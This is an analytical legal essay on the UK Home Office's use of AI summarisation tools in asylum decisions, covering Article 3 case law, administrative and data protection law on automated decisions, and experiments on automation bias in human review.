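In December 2025 a group of Council of Europe member states, including the UK, argued that the court should limit "inhuman or degrading treatment" under Article 3 to the most serious cases. Ministers planned to agree a political declaration on migration by May 2026. The declaration cannot amend the Convention, but the court may take notice of it. *D.M.* shows no sign of a narrower reading and became final in June without a rehearing by the Grand Chamber, but the court had decided it in March, before the declaration was due. A narrower reading would mainly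 affect claims about matters such as healthcare or prison conditions, and would be unlikely to weaken the duty to examine a credible fear of torture.

### What the barristers argue

Open Rights Group's opinion applies this case law to ACS and APS. According to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims*, the barristers Robin Allen KC and Dee Masters of Cloisters Chambers and Joshua Jackson of Doughty Street Chambers wrote the opinion. The opinion dates from March 2026, before the Home Office had rolled out ACS, so it relies on the pilot's 9% error rate, not the later 22%.

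The opinion is barristers' advice, and no court has to follow it. A campaign group commissioned it to explain how civil society could challenge government AI "whether through dialogue or litigation". It still deserves attention, partly because the barristers concede more than they would in a purely partisan document.

They think the Home Office clearly could not rely on AI to determine asylum claims, because Article 3 requires an independent and rigorous assessment. But they accept that AI assistance may be compatible with Article 3 if there are appropriate safeguards and human review, and if a human makes the final decision. They also say that "no issue would arise" if the official properly considers all the source material as well as the summaries.

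The dispute is about the cases in between. According to the barristers, a practice that creates a risk that officials will consider inaccurate information or overlook relevant facts would probably not be rigorous enough unless safeguards, such as a robust appeals process, reduced that risk. They say such a practice would expose asylum seekers to a significant risk of treatment that Article 3 forbids.

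The first step is persuasive. *F.G.* requires officials to assess what the applicant has told them, which they cannot do if they never read it. The concession about source material also fits the cases, which concern the quality of the examination and not the equipment used. A careless handwritten summary by a colleague would raise the same problem. ACS differs mainly in scale, since one badly worded prompt could cause the same kind of omission in thousands of files.

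*F.G.*, *Ilias and Ahmed* and *D.M.* all call for a rigorous assessment of the risk. The barristers also cite a passage in *M.S.S.* that requires independent scrutiny, but that passage concerns the right to an effective remedy. It applies more naturally to a tribunal than to a Home Office official, who is not independent of the Home Office whether or not they use AI.

Their final step, from a risk of errors to a significant risk of ill-treatment, is harder to establish. Suppose the Home Office decides 10,000 claims with ACS and 22% of the summaries are faulty. Suppose also that officials rely on the faulty summary in 220 of those 2,200 cases and wrongly refuse 22 claims as a result, and that appeals correct half of those refusals. Eleven people would wrongly lose their claims. Apart from the 22%, these numbers are invented, and the true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower.

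Eleven in 10,000 is a small average risk, and not all eleven would face torture after removal. A government lawyer could reasonably say that many ordinary human practices cause more errors. But under Article 3 the average matters little when a particular person is about to be removed, and for one of the eleven the risk of torture might be very high. The barristers' argument therefore seems stronger in an individual case with a serious omission than as a challenge to the tools as a whole, for which British courts have separate tests.

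### Would a later review make the error irrelevant?

If the applicant has not yet been removed, the Strasbourg court assesses the risk as it stands at the time of its own review. In *D.M.*, it relied on reports that did not exist when Sweden decided the case in 2023. A government could argue that a mistake in an old AI summary no longer matters, because the judges will look at all the evidence afresh. But even a careful refusal may become unlawful if conditions in the destination country deteriorate.

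British judges ask a similar question. The UK Supreme Court's *AAA (Syria) and others v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2023), the Rwanda case, requires a court to decide for itself whether removal would create a real risk, not just whether the minister had reasonable grounds for thinking that it would not. An applicant who gets such a hearing may have little reason to challenge the summary, and would do better to show the judge the answer in the transcript that the summary left out.

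But this reply depends on the applicant reaching a judge with the right evidence. If he is already abroad, the test is mainly what the state knew or ought to have known when it removed him. The Home Office ought to have known a fact in answer 58 of his interview transcript, even if no official read that answer. The state could not plead ignorance on the ground that the summary omitted it.

The Rwanda case also gives some support to the final step of the barristers' argument. If a foreign government's poor procedures can create a real risk of return to danger, a poor British procedure could in principle do the same. However, the failings in Rwanda went far beyond an unreliable summary.

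These rules may help explain why the question has not reached the court in Strasbourg. Applicants in the UK do not know when ACS has summarised their interviews, and many of those harmed by a mistake will win on appeal for other reasons. The court also usually drops a case once the applicant no longer faces removal. It can make exceptions for questions of wider importance, as it did in *F.G.*, where the deportation order had expired before the judgment.

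### Why "real risk" is a hard question for a language model

In a Verfassungsblog article, Ellen Hertz and colleagues doubt that language models can judge a real risk. They also point to the lack of any "ground truth". This lack is a problem with the question more than with any particular model.

Article 3 does not set a percentage for a real risk. Suppose, for illustration, that it were 10%. Nine in ten people who met the test would be safe after their return, so one applicant's safe return would be very weak evidence that refusing him was correct. To distinguish a group facing a 10% risk from one facing 5%, researchers would need to follow more than 400 comparable people in each group, but governments rarely track people after returning them. One country report quoted in *D.M.* describes knowledge about "westernised" people who have returned to Afghanistan as largely anecdotal.

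Training a model on past decisions would not fill this gap, because those decisions record what officials decided, not what happened to the applicants. Decisions also differ between countries, as they do between German branch offices. *D.M.* quotes figures from the European Council on Refugees and Exiles, a network of refugee organisations, on the share of Afghans who received protection in first decisions in 2023: 99% in Ireland, 93% in Germany, 52% in Sweden and 12% in Bulgaria. The network saw no credible or objective reason for the differences. Even the Grand Chamber divided by ten votes to seven in *J.K.*, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *General deterioration of security situation in Iraq entails a real risk* (2016). If a model agreed with past decisions 95% of the time, that would still not show that it could identify danger.

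Ellen Hertz and colleagues add that prediction works best when the future resembles the past, and in the countries refugees flee it often doesn't. They also describe deciding asylum claims more as finding the best explanation of incomplete evidence than as applying a fixed rule. They wrote in November 2025, and newer models may well reason better about uncertain evidence. But even a better model would still lack a record of what happened to people after removal.

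This is a good reason not to trust an accuracy score for a system that recommends asylum outcomes. It does not show that human officials judge the risk better, because they lack that record too. The paper stresses how arbitrary human decisions are, and notes that other scholars have called the asylum system "refugee roulette". If AI and human judgments disagreed, there would often be no way to tell which was right.

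The objection also has less force against ACS and APS, which do not estimate the risk to an applicant. They can still affect the estimate, because choosing what to include in a summary requires judging what matters. A detail that seems trivial when the question is whether harm is likely may be important when the question is whether there is a real risk, especially combined with other details. A developcould test this by having asylum lawyers mark the important facts in a set of transcripts and counting how many the tool keeps. The lawyers would sometimes disagree, but this would be far easier than testing predictions of who will be safe.

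Ellen Hertz and colleagues support some uses of AI that might make an examination more rigorous. Software could highlight parts of a case that officials commonly overlook, or alert an official who has refused many claims in a row. It could also present an explanation for each possible outcome, so that the official has to consider why her first impression might be wrong. In *F.G.* or *D.M.*, a prompt about the conversion or the combined risks might have led the Swedish authorities to do what the Strasbourg court later required.

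### Decisions that leave someone destitute

Administrative decisions other than removals can also breach Article 3. The applicant in *M.S.S.* lived for months on the streets of Athens, without food, washing facilities or a safe place to sleep, while Greece failed to deal with his asylum claim. The court found that Greece had breached Article 3 by leaving him in extreme poverty when it had a duty to look after asylum seekers.

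The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, reached a similar result in *R (Limbuela) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2005). The government had refused support to asylum seekers because they had not claimed asylum soon enough after arriving, and the law prevented them from working. The judges held that this combination could amount to inhuman or degrading treatment by the state. The government had to act once a person faced an imminent prospect of serious suffering from a lack of shelter, food or other basic necessities.

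An AI tool could contribute to a breach of the ban on inhuman treatment. It might wrongly flag an asylum seeker's application for support as late or fraudulent, and an official might accept the flag and leave her on the street in winter. The argument for a breach would depend on how severely she suffered, whether she had any other help, and whether the state was responsible for her situation, not on whether AI or a human made the first mistake.

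Most mistakes about benefits fall well short of the minimum severity that Article 3 requires, which depends on all the circumstances. A claimant who loses a month's payments may suffer real hardship, but she can usually turn to savings, work, relatives or another form of support. The decision may still be unlawful under the benefit rules, data protection law or the rights to privacy and property. The duty to examine a risk rigorously also comes mainly from removal cases, so a badly reasoned benefit decision that leaves nobody destitute is unlikely to breach Article 3.

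Even when living conditions are very poor, a court may rule on other grounds. In March 2026 the High Court considered the cases of two asylum-seeking mothers who had spent long periods with their families in hotel rooms, one of them sharing a bed with a son. The UK Human Rights Blog reports that the judge called her living conditions "incompatible with personal dignity", but he based his decision on the Home Secretary's statutory duty to provide adequate accommodation. That duty is easier to enforce than Article 3, because accommodation can be inadequate without coming close to inhuman treatment.

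Visa mistakes usually raise even less of an Article 3 problem. A tourist who is wrongly refused a visa may lose money or miss a wedding, but the refusal does not expose her to torture. Even someone who needs a visa to escape danger will struggle to rely on the Convention from abroad. In *M.N. and Others v. Belgium* (2020), the Strasbourg court held that a Syrian family did not come within Belgium's jurisdiction merely by applying for visas at its embassy in Beirut. But if an applicant is already in the country and will have to leave when her application fails, and she has told the authorities that she fears torture at home, they must examine that risk before they remove her, whatever kind of application she made.

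## When does the human official count as the one who decided?

An official who signs an asylum refusal makes it the state's decision, but she may not have decided the claim as the law requires. Suppose a Home Office caseworker refuses an Iraqi man's claim after reading an Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) tool summary of his interview, without opening the transcript. The UK is responsible for that refusal whichever company's model wrote the summary, and it could not excuse removing him to a place where he would be tortured by blaming the software. But courts also look at whether she exercised her own judgment on the evidence. If she didn't, a judge may quash the refusal without finding that the man is in danger.

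An official's signature is weak evidence that she exercised judgment. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, count a human as "in the loop" if the process cannot produce an effective decision without her, so a mandatory sign-off qualifies even if she approves everything. Every Home Office caseworker is in the loop by that standard, since neither ACS nor APS can issue a refusal. They therefore ask separately whether she has the information, capacity and authority to make her position meaningful. They add that people in the same position may form their views independently of the machine or through it. A caseworker who knows the Iraqi man's story only from ACS forms her view through the machine, even though she alone decides what to do about it.

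### Delegation, fettering and relevant evidence

English judges developed their rules about official decisions assuming that a rational human would make those decisions. Open Rights Group's barristers say it is not yet clear how these rules will apply to AI. Three of the rules are relevant to who counts as having made a decision.

Under the rule against unlawful delegation, whoever holds a statutory power must exercise it themselves, using independent judgment. A long-standing exception usually allows civil servants to decide in their minister's name. A caseworker would come close to unlawful delegation if software recommended refusals and she adopted every one without thinking. ACS and APS do not recommend outcomes, so this argument is hard to use against them.

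An official fetters her discretion when she follows a rule or policy so rigidly that she will not consider whether the case before her is different. Suppose APS returns the answer that militias in western Iraq do not generally target the brothers of men they have arrested. The caseworker may give that answer weight. If she treats it as conclusive and will not consider the Iraqi man's evidence that militiamen asked for him by name, she has fettered her judgment. The term fits asylum a little awkwardly, because the official has no discretion to refuse protection to a person who meets the definition of a refugee. It fits better where the law leaves a real choice, such as whether to waive a fee.

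The barristers do not think caseworkers are breaking either rule because, on their current understanding, caseworkers use the tools as an aid and do not appear to be abdicating or delegating the decision, giving up their independent judgment or fettering their discretion. The barristers add that this could change depending on how caseworkers use the tools in practice. That caution is sensible, because the Home Office has refused to tell Open Rights Group how caseworkers use the tools.

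A decision-maker must consider everything the law requires her to consider and everything obviously relevant, which in an asylum claim includes the applicant's testimony and the CPINs. In their main criticism, the barristers argue that it is not enough for an AI tool to have taken something into account if the official has not properly considered it herself. If she relies on the summaries instead of fully examining the evidence, and they have left out something relevant, there is a significant risk that her decision is unlawful.

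Courts have already ruled on officials who relied on incomplete summaries from their staff. In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), an Australian minister decided a land claim from a departmental brief that left out a mining company's submissions about the harm it would suffer. The High Court of Australia held that he had failed to consider those submissions, even though his department had them on file. In a 2005 case about a herbal remedy, the English Court of Appeal likewise refused to treat a minister as knowing whatever his civil servants knew. If a minister is not treated as knowing what his own expert staff know, it is hard to see why a caseworker should be treated as knowing what a language model has processed.

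But these cases also limit the barristers' argument, because they allow a minister to decide from a summary that covers the important points. By analogy, a caseworker who read only a very good summary might have considered the relevant evidence. There is reason to expect more of her, though, because reading the file is a large part of her job, whereas a minister cannot read every file in the department. Judges also examine asylum decisions with particular rigour, and expect the reasons to show that the official properly considered every factor that might help the applicant. A short summary of a 50-page interview will rarely contain all of these factors.

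The Home Office's rule, as Norris stated it to Parliament, is stricter than the one for ministers because it requires caseworkers to read all the evidence. Courts generally require departments to follow their own policies unless they have a good reason not to. The barristers doubt that this makes the government's general AI guidance binding as a whole, but they think the Home Office would have to follow any policy it issued on AI in asylum decisions. If such a policy repeated Norris's rule, a caseworker who skipped the transcript would probably be acting unlawfully, even if the summary was accurate. A judge might still let the refusal stand if reading the transcript would have made no difference.

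### When a score becomes a decision

Data protection law has a narrower test. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. These decisions still require safeguards, which for contracts and consent must include at least the right to human intervention, to put one's case and to contest the decision. An asylum refusal has legal effects, so any dispute would be about whether it was solely automated.

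The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, made it much harder for a government to argue that an official's signature is enough to make the decision theirs. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and sends the scores to lenders. After a lender refused OQ a loan, SCHUFA disclosed the score but would not explain in detail how it had calculated it. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

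The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. A German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a commentary from a London barristers' chambers. The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in protection. People have a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to provide this information and the bank usually would not have it. The CJEU read the right to this information broadly in a later case about a refused mobile phone contract, according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*.

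The result depended heavily on how the banks behaved. As Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out, the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding. The same score could presumably fall outside Article 22 if lenders often departed from it, but the court did not say how often that would have to be.

The European Commission has proposed moving Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the digital rights network EDRi (2026). EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) notes that a draft from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, appeared to drop that change.

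### The Austrian employment service

The fullest application of SCHUFA to a public authority was in a case about AMAS, a statistical model that Austria's employment service developed to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. It used ten kinds of data, including age, gender, education, health and care responsibilities, to sort people into groups with high, medium and low chances. Advisers were to discuss the result with the jobseeker and make the final assessment. The service planned to make the tool compulsory from January 2021, but the data protection authority banned it in August 2020.

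The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December because advisers had the final say. Three years later, and two weeks after SCHUFA, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court overturned that judgment in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023). It reasoned that the bank in SCHUFA had also had the final say. Training and instructions might show that advisers did not rely only on the model, but the model could still be decisive in how they grouped people. The lower court had not established what else advisers considered or how much weight they gave it, so the judges sent the case back.

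The Austrian judges went further than SCHUFA by applying the same test to a single organisation. SCHUFA involved two organisations, and part of the CJEU's reasoning was that the bank could not explain the agency's score. The employment service had built the model and employed the advisers, so it could explain both the model and the advisers' decisions.

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the employment service, after examining the advisers' role more closely. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* sets out the reasons. Advisers always interviewed the jobseeker before assessing her chances. They received an explanation of each classification, could ask a colleague to check whether it was plausible, and had training on factors the model ignored, such as debt, housing and motivation. When an adviser corrected a result,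 the software could not change it back. Managers could see how often advisers made corrections, and could intervene if someone routinely accepted the model's results. The court concluded that advisers were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the calculated value in each case.

The data protection authority had cited expert reports suggesting that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations without exercising discretion. The court rejected this concern because, given the advisers' instructions and the controls, it saw no indication that they would let AMAS decide. That reasoning is not fully convincing, because AMAS had run only as a pilot and had never become compulsory nationwide, so such indications had little opportunity to appear. The judgment is better evidence of what a well-designed review process looks like than of how advisers under time pressure would have behaved.

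VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the employment service deleted everything connected with AMAS after the ban, at a loss of about €2.5 million, and that its head said it would not revive the project despite winning the case. He added that today one would probably use AI instead of the old regression calculations. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the court allowed no ordinary appeal but that the authority could still try an extraordinary one.

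The Supreme Administrative Court has since made SCHUFA harder to rely on. In Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), a man wanted a credit agency to explain its score after a mail-order company had looked it up. A lower court had ruled for him because such scores are an important factor in how companies treat customers. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling because the lower court had not identified any decision about him that the score had shaped. A refused asylum seeker could meet this requirement more easily by pointing to the refusal, but he would still have to show that the software largely determined it.

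These cases matter for the German plans described earlier. The federal government's assurance that automated procedures do not shape asylum decisions "in any binding way" is not enough under the SCHUFA test, because the banks were not bound by SCHUFA's scores either. The dialect software DIAS may be the closest existing parallel in asylum, because it also produces percentages about a person. If BAMF officials refused nearly everyone whose dialect did not match their account, a refused applicant's lawyer could argue that the dialect report was itself an automated decision. If officials often accepted applicants' explanations for a mismatch, that argument would be much weaker. The BAMF could show which is true by publishing how its decisions differ between matches and mismatches.

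### Australia and Canada

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), it was the citizen who wanted a computer-generated letter to count as a decision. Mr Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.1 million, including about A$300,000 in interest, according to the article *'It is a bad look'*. In December 2014 the office sent him a letter that appeared to say a payment of about A$839,000 would settle the whole debt. An officer had produced the letter from a bulk template and, as Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required* explains, could not change the text or the interest calculation.

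The tax office later refused to waive all the interest. Mr Pintarich argued that it no longer had the power to refuse, because the letter had already waived it. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), the first judge rejected this argument because neither the letter nor the circumstances showed that the authorised officer had deliberated, assessed or analysed anything. On appeal, two of the three judges agreed that there had been no decision, because there had been no mental process of reaching a conclusion. Justice Kerr dissented, warning that the legal idea of a decision could not stay the same while governments automated more of their work. *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* (Campbell, 2018) reports that the High Court of Australia refused to hear a further appeal because it had too little prospect of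 success.

The majority's test gives weight to human judgment, but it allowed the tax office to disown its own letter. By the same reasoning, an asylum applicant could argue that the Home Office had not yet decided his claim if a caseworker sent out a machine-written refusal without thinking about it. If the letter granted asylum, the Home Office could use that argument against him. The test does not help much with ACS, because even a caseworker who reads only the summary goes through some mental process before she refuses a claim.

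Legislation can also remove the requirement that a person think about the case, while still settling who is responsible. Australia's Migration Act, for example, lets the minister use computer programs for certain decisions and treats the results as the minister's own.

Canadian courts have been more relaxed about software than European ones. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an officer at the visa post in Ankara had refused a work permit because he was not satisfied that the applicant would leave Canada at the end of his stay, according to the Canadian Immigration Lawyers Association (CILA). The applicant argued that the refusal rested on artificial intelligence in the form of Chinook, a program for processing applications. CILA's *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the Use of Assisted Decision-Making Tools* reports that he questioned Chinook's reliability and objected to machine learning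 replacing human input.

Justice Brown found on the evidence that a visa officer had made the decision. He accepted that it "had input assembled by artificial intelligence" (quoted by BC Injury Law), but thought the court should look at the decision itself and whether it was reasonable. Whether Chinook, the program involved, is AI at all is disputed. Canada's immigration department says it presents existing data in a more convenient form and neither makes nor recommends decisions, according to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*.

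Chinook can still influence an officer, because it lets her view many applications together, marks possible concerns with "risk indicators" and generates notes for common kinds of refusal. Meurrens on Immigration reports that an on-screen message warns officers that Chinook "does not replace reviewing documents" and tells them to write an individual note if the generated one does not reflect their reasons. The warning is useful, but it does not show whether officers follow it. *Haghshenas* is therefore a weak precedent for the view that a human name on the decision is always enough. The judge relied on the record in that case, and an applicant with evidence that an officer merely pasted in generated reasons would have a stronger argument.

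Applicants have since tried that argument. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), two applicants for a study permit and a visitor visa said that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion. According to a judgment of the Federal Court of Canada, they also complained that the department had not kept some of the information Chinook produced, so a judge could not see what the officer had seen. The court found the refusals unreasonable, according to Otchengco. But without those records, it is difficult to prove how far the software influenced an officer.

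The four cases do not give a single rule, because the judges were interpreting different laws. SCHUFA and the Austrian judgment concern the right not to face a solely automated decision, *Pintarich* concerns what counts as a decision under tax law, and *Haghshenas* concerns whether a refusal was reasonable. The Austrian judgment would help an asylum lawyer in Europe most, because the Supreme Administrative Court was willing to examine how a decision was reached even when an official had the final say. In the UK, however, Parliament has changed the law.

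### The UK's new rules

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has replaced it with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026:

- Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement" in the taking of it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using software to evaluate personal characteristics.
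- Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as data about a person's ethnicity, religion, politics or health. They need the person's explicit consent, or both a contractual or legal basis and a substantial public interest.
- Article 22C requires safeguards for significant solely automated decisions. The organisation must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.
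- Article 22D lets the government make regulations on what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement.

The Act relaxed the old prohibition for most private decisions, such as an ordinary loan refusal, but relaxed it less for asylum. An asylum interview is largely about ethnicity, religion and politics, so Article 22B would normally apply to a solely automated refusal. The Home Office would also have difficulty complying with Article 22C, because it does not tell applicants about ACS or APS.

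It is therefore very important to the Home Office that its caseworkers' involvement is meaningful. The new articles do not specify how much caseworkers must read. The Information Commissioner is more specific in guidance on AI written for the old Article 22, and expects reviewers to weigh up the system's output, consider all the available input data, and have the authority and competence to disagree. For ACS, the input data is the interview transcript. British courts may take SCHUFA into account but are not bound by it, because the CJEU decided it after the UK had left the EU. The reference to profiling in Article 22A gives judges another reason to look at how much work the software did.

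### Three caseworkers

Suppose three caseworkers each receive an ACS summary of the Iraqi man's interview. The summary is correct that militiamen visited the family home, but it omits that they came back and asked for him by name.

One caseworker reads only the summary and refuses him asylum because he seems to face no more danger than his neighbours. She has probably acted unlawfully, because she never considered an obviously important part of his evidence. But it is much less clear that her decision was solely automated. The summary did not include a recommendation to refuse, and another official might have granted asylum on the same text. She had far more left to decide than an official who receives a score that leads to refusal in almost all cases. The Home Office could say that she weighed the facts and reached her own conclusion. The man's lawyer could answer that her involvement was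 not meaningful because, although she had the authority to disagree with the summary, she lacked the information she needed to know that she should.

The lawyer's argument would be stronger if the summary evaluated the man as well as describing his account. A sentence such as "the applicant was inconsistent about when the militia came" is close to a finding about his credibility. If caseworkers nearly always refused after seeing such sentences, and rarely checked them, the process would begin to resemble the one in SCHUFA. Nobody outside the Home Office can currently tell whether this happens.

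A colleague reads the whole transcript and the country evidence, and uses the summary only to navigate the file. If she considers what she has read, she clearly counts as the decision-maker under all of these tests. She may still refuse the man for bad reasons, which he could challenge in the ordinary way. The summary might also have shaped what she noticed in the transcript, which is a question for the experiments on human reviewers. The law has no practical way to measure that influence on one person, and the barristers do not object to this way of working.

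The hardest case is a caseworker who spot-checks. Suppose the summary contains 20 statements and she compares five of them, chosen at random, with the transcript. If one statement is invented, she has a 25% chance of checking it. But the omitted second visit is not among the 20 statements, so she will miss it unless she happens to read that passage of the transcript. She can find omissions reliably only by checking the whole transcript against the summary, which takes about as long as reading the transcript.

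Spot-checking probably makes her involvement meaningful for data protection purposes, at least if she corrects the mistakes she finds and looks further when something seems odd. The refusal could still be challenged on the ground that she failed to consider relevant evidence. A judge would ask whether she had considered what the man said about the second visit, not whether five checks out of 20 was a reasonable number. Her decision would be lawful if the unread parts of the transcript contained nothing important, but she could not know that without reading them.

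The public law duty to consider relevant evidence is likely to matter more to asylum seekers than the rules on solely automated decisions. It applies even when a human clearly took part, and it directly addresses the main danger of a summary. The data protection rules would matter more if the Home Office adopted a tool that scored applicants or recommended outcomes.

### Lawyers must check AI text, but must officials?

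The immigration tribunals are already strict with lawyers who use AI carelessly. In the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), where UK stands for an anonymous appellant, an immigration adviser had cited a nonexistent Court of Appeal case, *Horleston*. He first denied "unequivocally" using an AI model to draft the grounds of appeal, but later concluded that he had probably clicked on Google's AI Mode by accident. When the judges asked Google's AI about *Horleston*, its answers listed several different panels of judges as having decided the case.

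The tribunal held that anyone who uses non-specialist AI for legal research or drafting must check the output rigorously. Lawyers who delegate the work remain responsible for its accuracy, and a supervisor who lets a junior colleague's false citation through is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who misses his own. Those who fail to check should generally expect the tribunal to refer them to their regulator. The tribunal would have referred the adviser in this case if he had not already reported himself.

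The tribunal has also changed its claim form for judicial review. A lawyer must now sign a statement that every case cited exists, can be found using the citation, and supports the point it is cited for. This makes one person answerable for each citation. In a second case before the tribunal, the grounds of challenge were unsigned and cited several authorities that a judge could not find, so he first had to order the firm to say who had written the grounds.

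Home Office caseworkers do not appear to face an equal standard. On paper their duty is broader, going beyond checking what they quote. But the department's quality checks cover only some decisions. Caseworkers are not known to have to sign a statement that they have read the transcript, and they have no outside regulator comparable to the one for solicitors. If they rely on a false summary, the usual legal consequence is that the department loses the case and has to decide the claim again. The same applies if they cite an invented document, as a judge accused the Home Office of doing in July 2026.

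Some of this difference is justified. The tribunal depends on lawyers to be truthful about the law, and a lawyer usually chooses which tools to use. A caseworker's employer gives her ACS and decides how many cases she must handle. Punishing her personally for a faulty summary could be unfair and might encourage her to hide mistakes. The tribunal's harsher view of supervisors suggests that it would be fairer to hold senior managers responsible for giving staff a tool without enough time or training to check it.

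But these reasons do not justify holding a refusal letter to a lower standard than a citation. A lawyer who cites an invented case wastes the judge's time and may damage the client's appeal, while an official who relies on an unchecked summary could contribute to someone being removed to face torture. The Home Office could adapt the tribunal's form at little cost. A caseworker would confirm that she had read the whole transcript and that each statement she attributes to the applicant appears at the answer she cites. If she had too little time to read the transcript, she could not honestly sign, and her managers would learn about the problem before the applicant received the decision.

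## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Human reviewers catch some of a machine's mistakes but miss many. In several recent experiments, people were more accurate with AI assistance than without it, yet they often accepted its errors. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on officials who decide asylum claims with AI summaries, so the closest evidence comes from doctors, law students and people recruited online. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks. It is therefore hard to say how well a caseworker with a 50-page transcript and a backlog would do.

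### How review fails

Automation bias includes both accepting a false statement in an AI-generated summary and failing to notice an omission. An official can notice an omission only if she knows what the summary should have contained.

An official who reads the summary first may also anchor on it. If it mentions a militia visit in passing, she may treat the second visit as minor even when she reads the man's own account of it. Time pressure makes these problems worse, because checking is usually the easiest part of the work to cut. They can affect any AI output, including scores and recommendations.

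Advice from a computer makes selective adherence possible, which means following advice more readily when it fits a prejudice. It also gives officials a way to avoid blame. An official who wrongly overrides a high fraud score may have to explain why, while a colleague who followed it can point to the computer. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that officials may follow a computer's advice to minimise their responsibility. It also quotes a warning that people often "rubber stamp" a prepared decision because they lack the time, context or skills to do better.

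A neutral summary gives no advice, so selective adherence and fear of blame should matter much less for ACS than for a tool that scores applicants. They could still matter if a summary evaluated the applicant. For example, an official who already distrusts people from western Iraq may readily accept a sentence that describes one of them as inconsistent.

### Experiments with scores and recommendations

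Most of the research before 2025 tested scores and predictions. In a 2019 experiment, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked 554 people recruited online to predict whether criminal defendants would miss court or face a new arrest before trial. Participants who saw a risk score made less accurate predictions than the score alone. The score also raised their estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white ones.

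Green and Chen's 2021 experiment is more worrying for governments, because it suggests that a score can change what people care about. In the experiment, 2,140 members of the public made simulated decisions about pretrial detention and government loans. Seeing a risk score made participants more sensitive to risk in the detention cases, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan cases, it made them more cautious, which reduced government aid by 8.3%. A fraud score in an asylum file might similarly make an official worry more about granting a false claim, even though Article 3 requires her to ask whether the applicant faces a real risk.

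Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human AI interactions in public sector decision making*, tested whether people defer to algorithms more than to human experts. Dutch participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people did not follow the algorithm's prediction more than the expert's.

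A second experiment, with 904 participants, had the same result. It also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. They did this about equally for algorithmic and human advice.

This is good evidence against one kind of automation bias, but it does not show that people catch a machine's mistakes. Participants could have followed bad advice too often from both sources. The result also suggests that removing the algorithm would not remove the prejudice, since people had the same opportunity to act on their prejudice when the advice came from a human.

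In the third experiment, 1,345 Dutch civil servants showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The researchers ran it shortly after the childcare benefits affair, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. The civil servants may therefore have been unusually alert to this problem, rather than generally better than the public at avoiding it. The experiment cannot show how long such alertness lasts.

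A 2025 experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had a less encouraging result. About 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made simulated hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were about as likely to follow the advice of a discriminatory system as that of one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. An individual overseer has little chance of noticing discrimination, because a single rejection looks much the same whether or not the system treats a whole group badly. An auditor can look for it by comparing how groups are treated across a thousand decisions.

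In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) infer that better AI models may lead to poorer outcomes when humans work with them. They base this on a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covered over a hundred experiments. On average, humans and AI together did significantly worse than whichever of them was better alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while people gained when they used AI to create something. Combining the two reduced performance where the AI was better than the human and improved it where the AI was not.

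That inference goes too far, because the meta-analysis also found that people with AI did better on average than people without it. The "loss" was measured against the AI alone, so a better model can increase it while still improving the final decision. For asylum, the sensible comparison is between a caseworker with ACS and the same caseworker without it, since ACS cannot decide a claim alone. The meta-analysis does undermine the assumption that a human reviewer reliably removes a system's errors without adding new ones.

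### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to be incorrect. Officials then examined the highest-scoring applications by hand. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report, they were not told why an application had scored highly. Not having Dutch nationality could raise the score.

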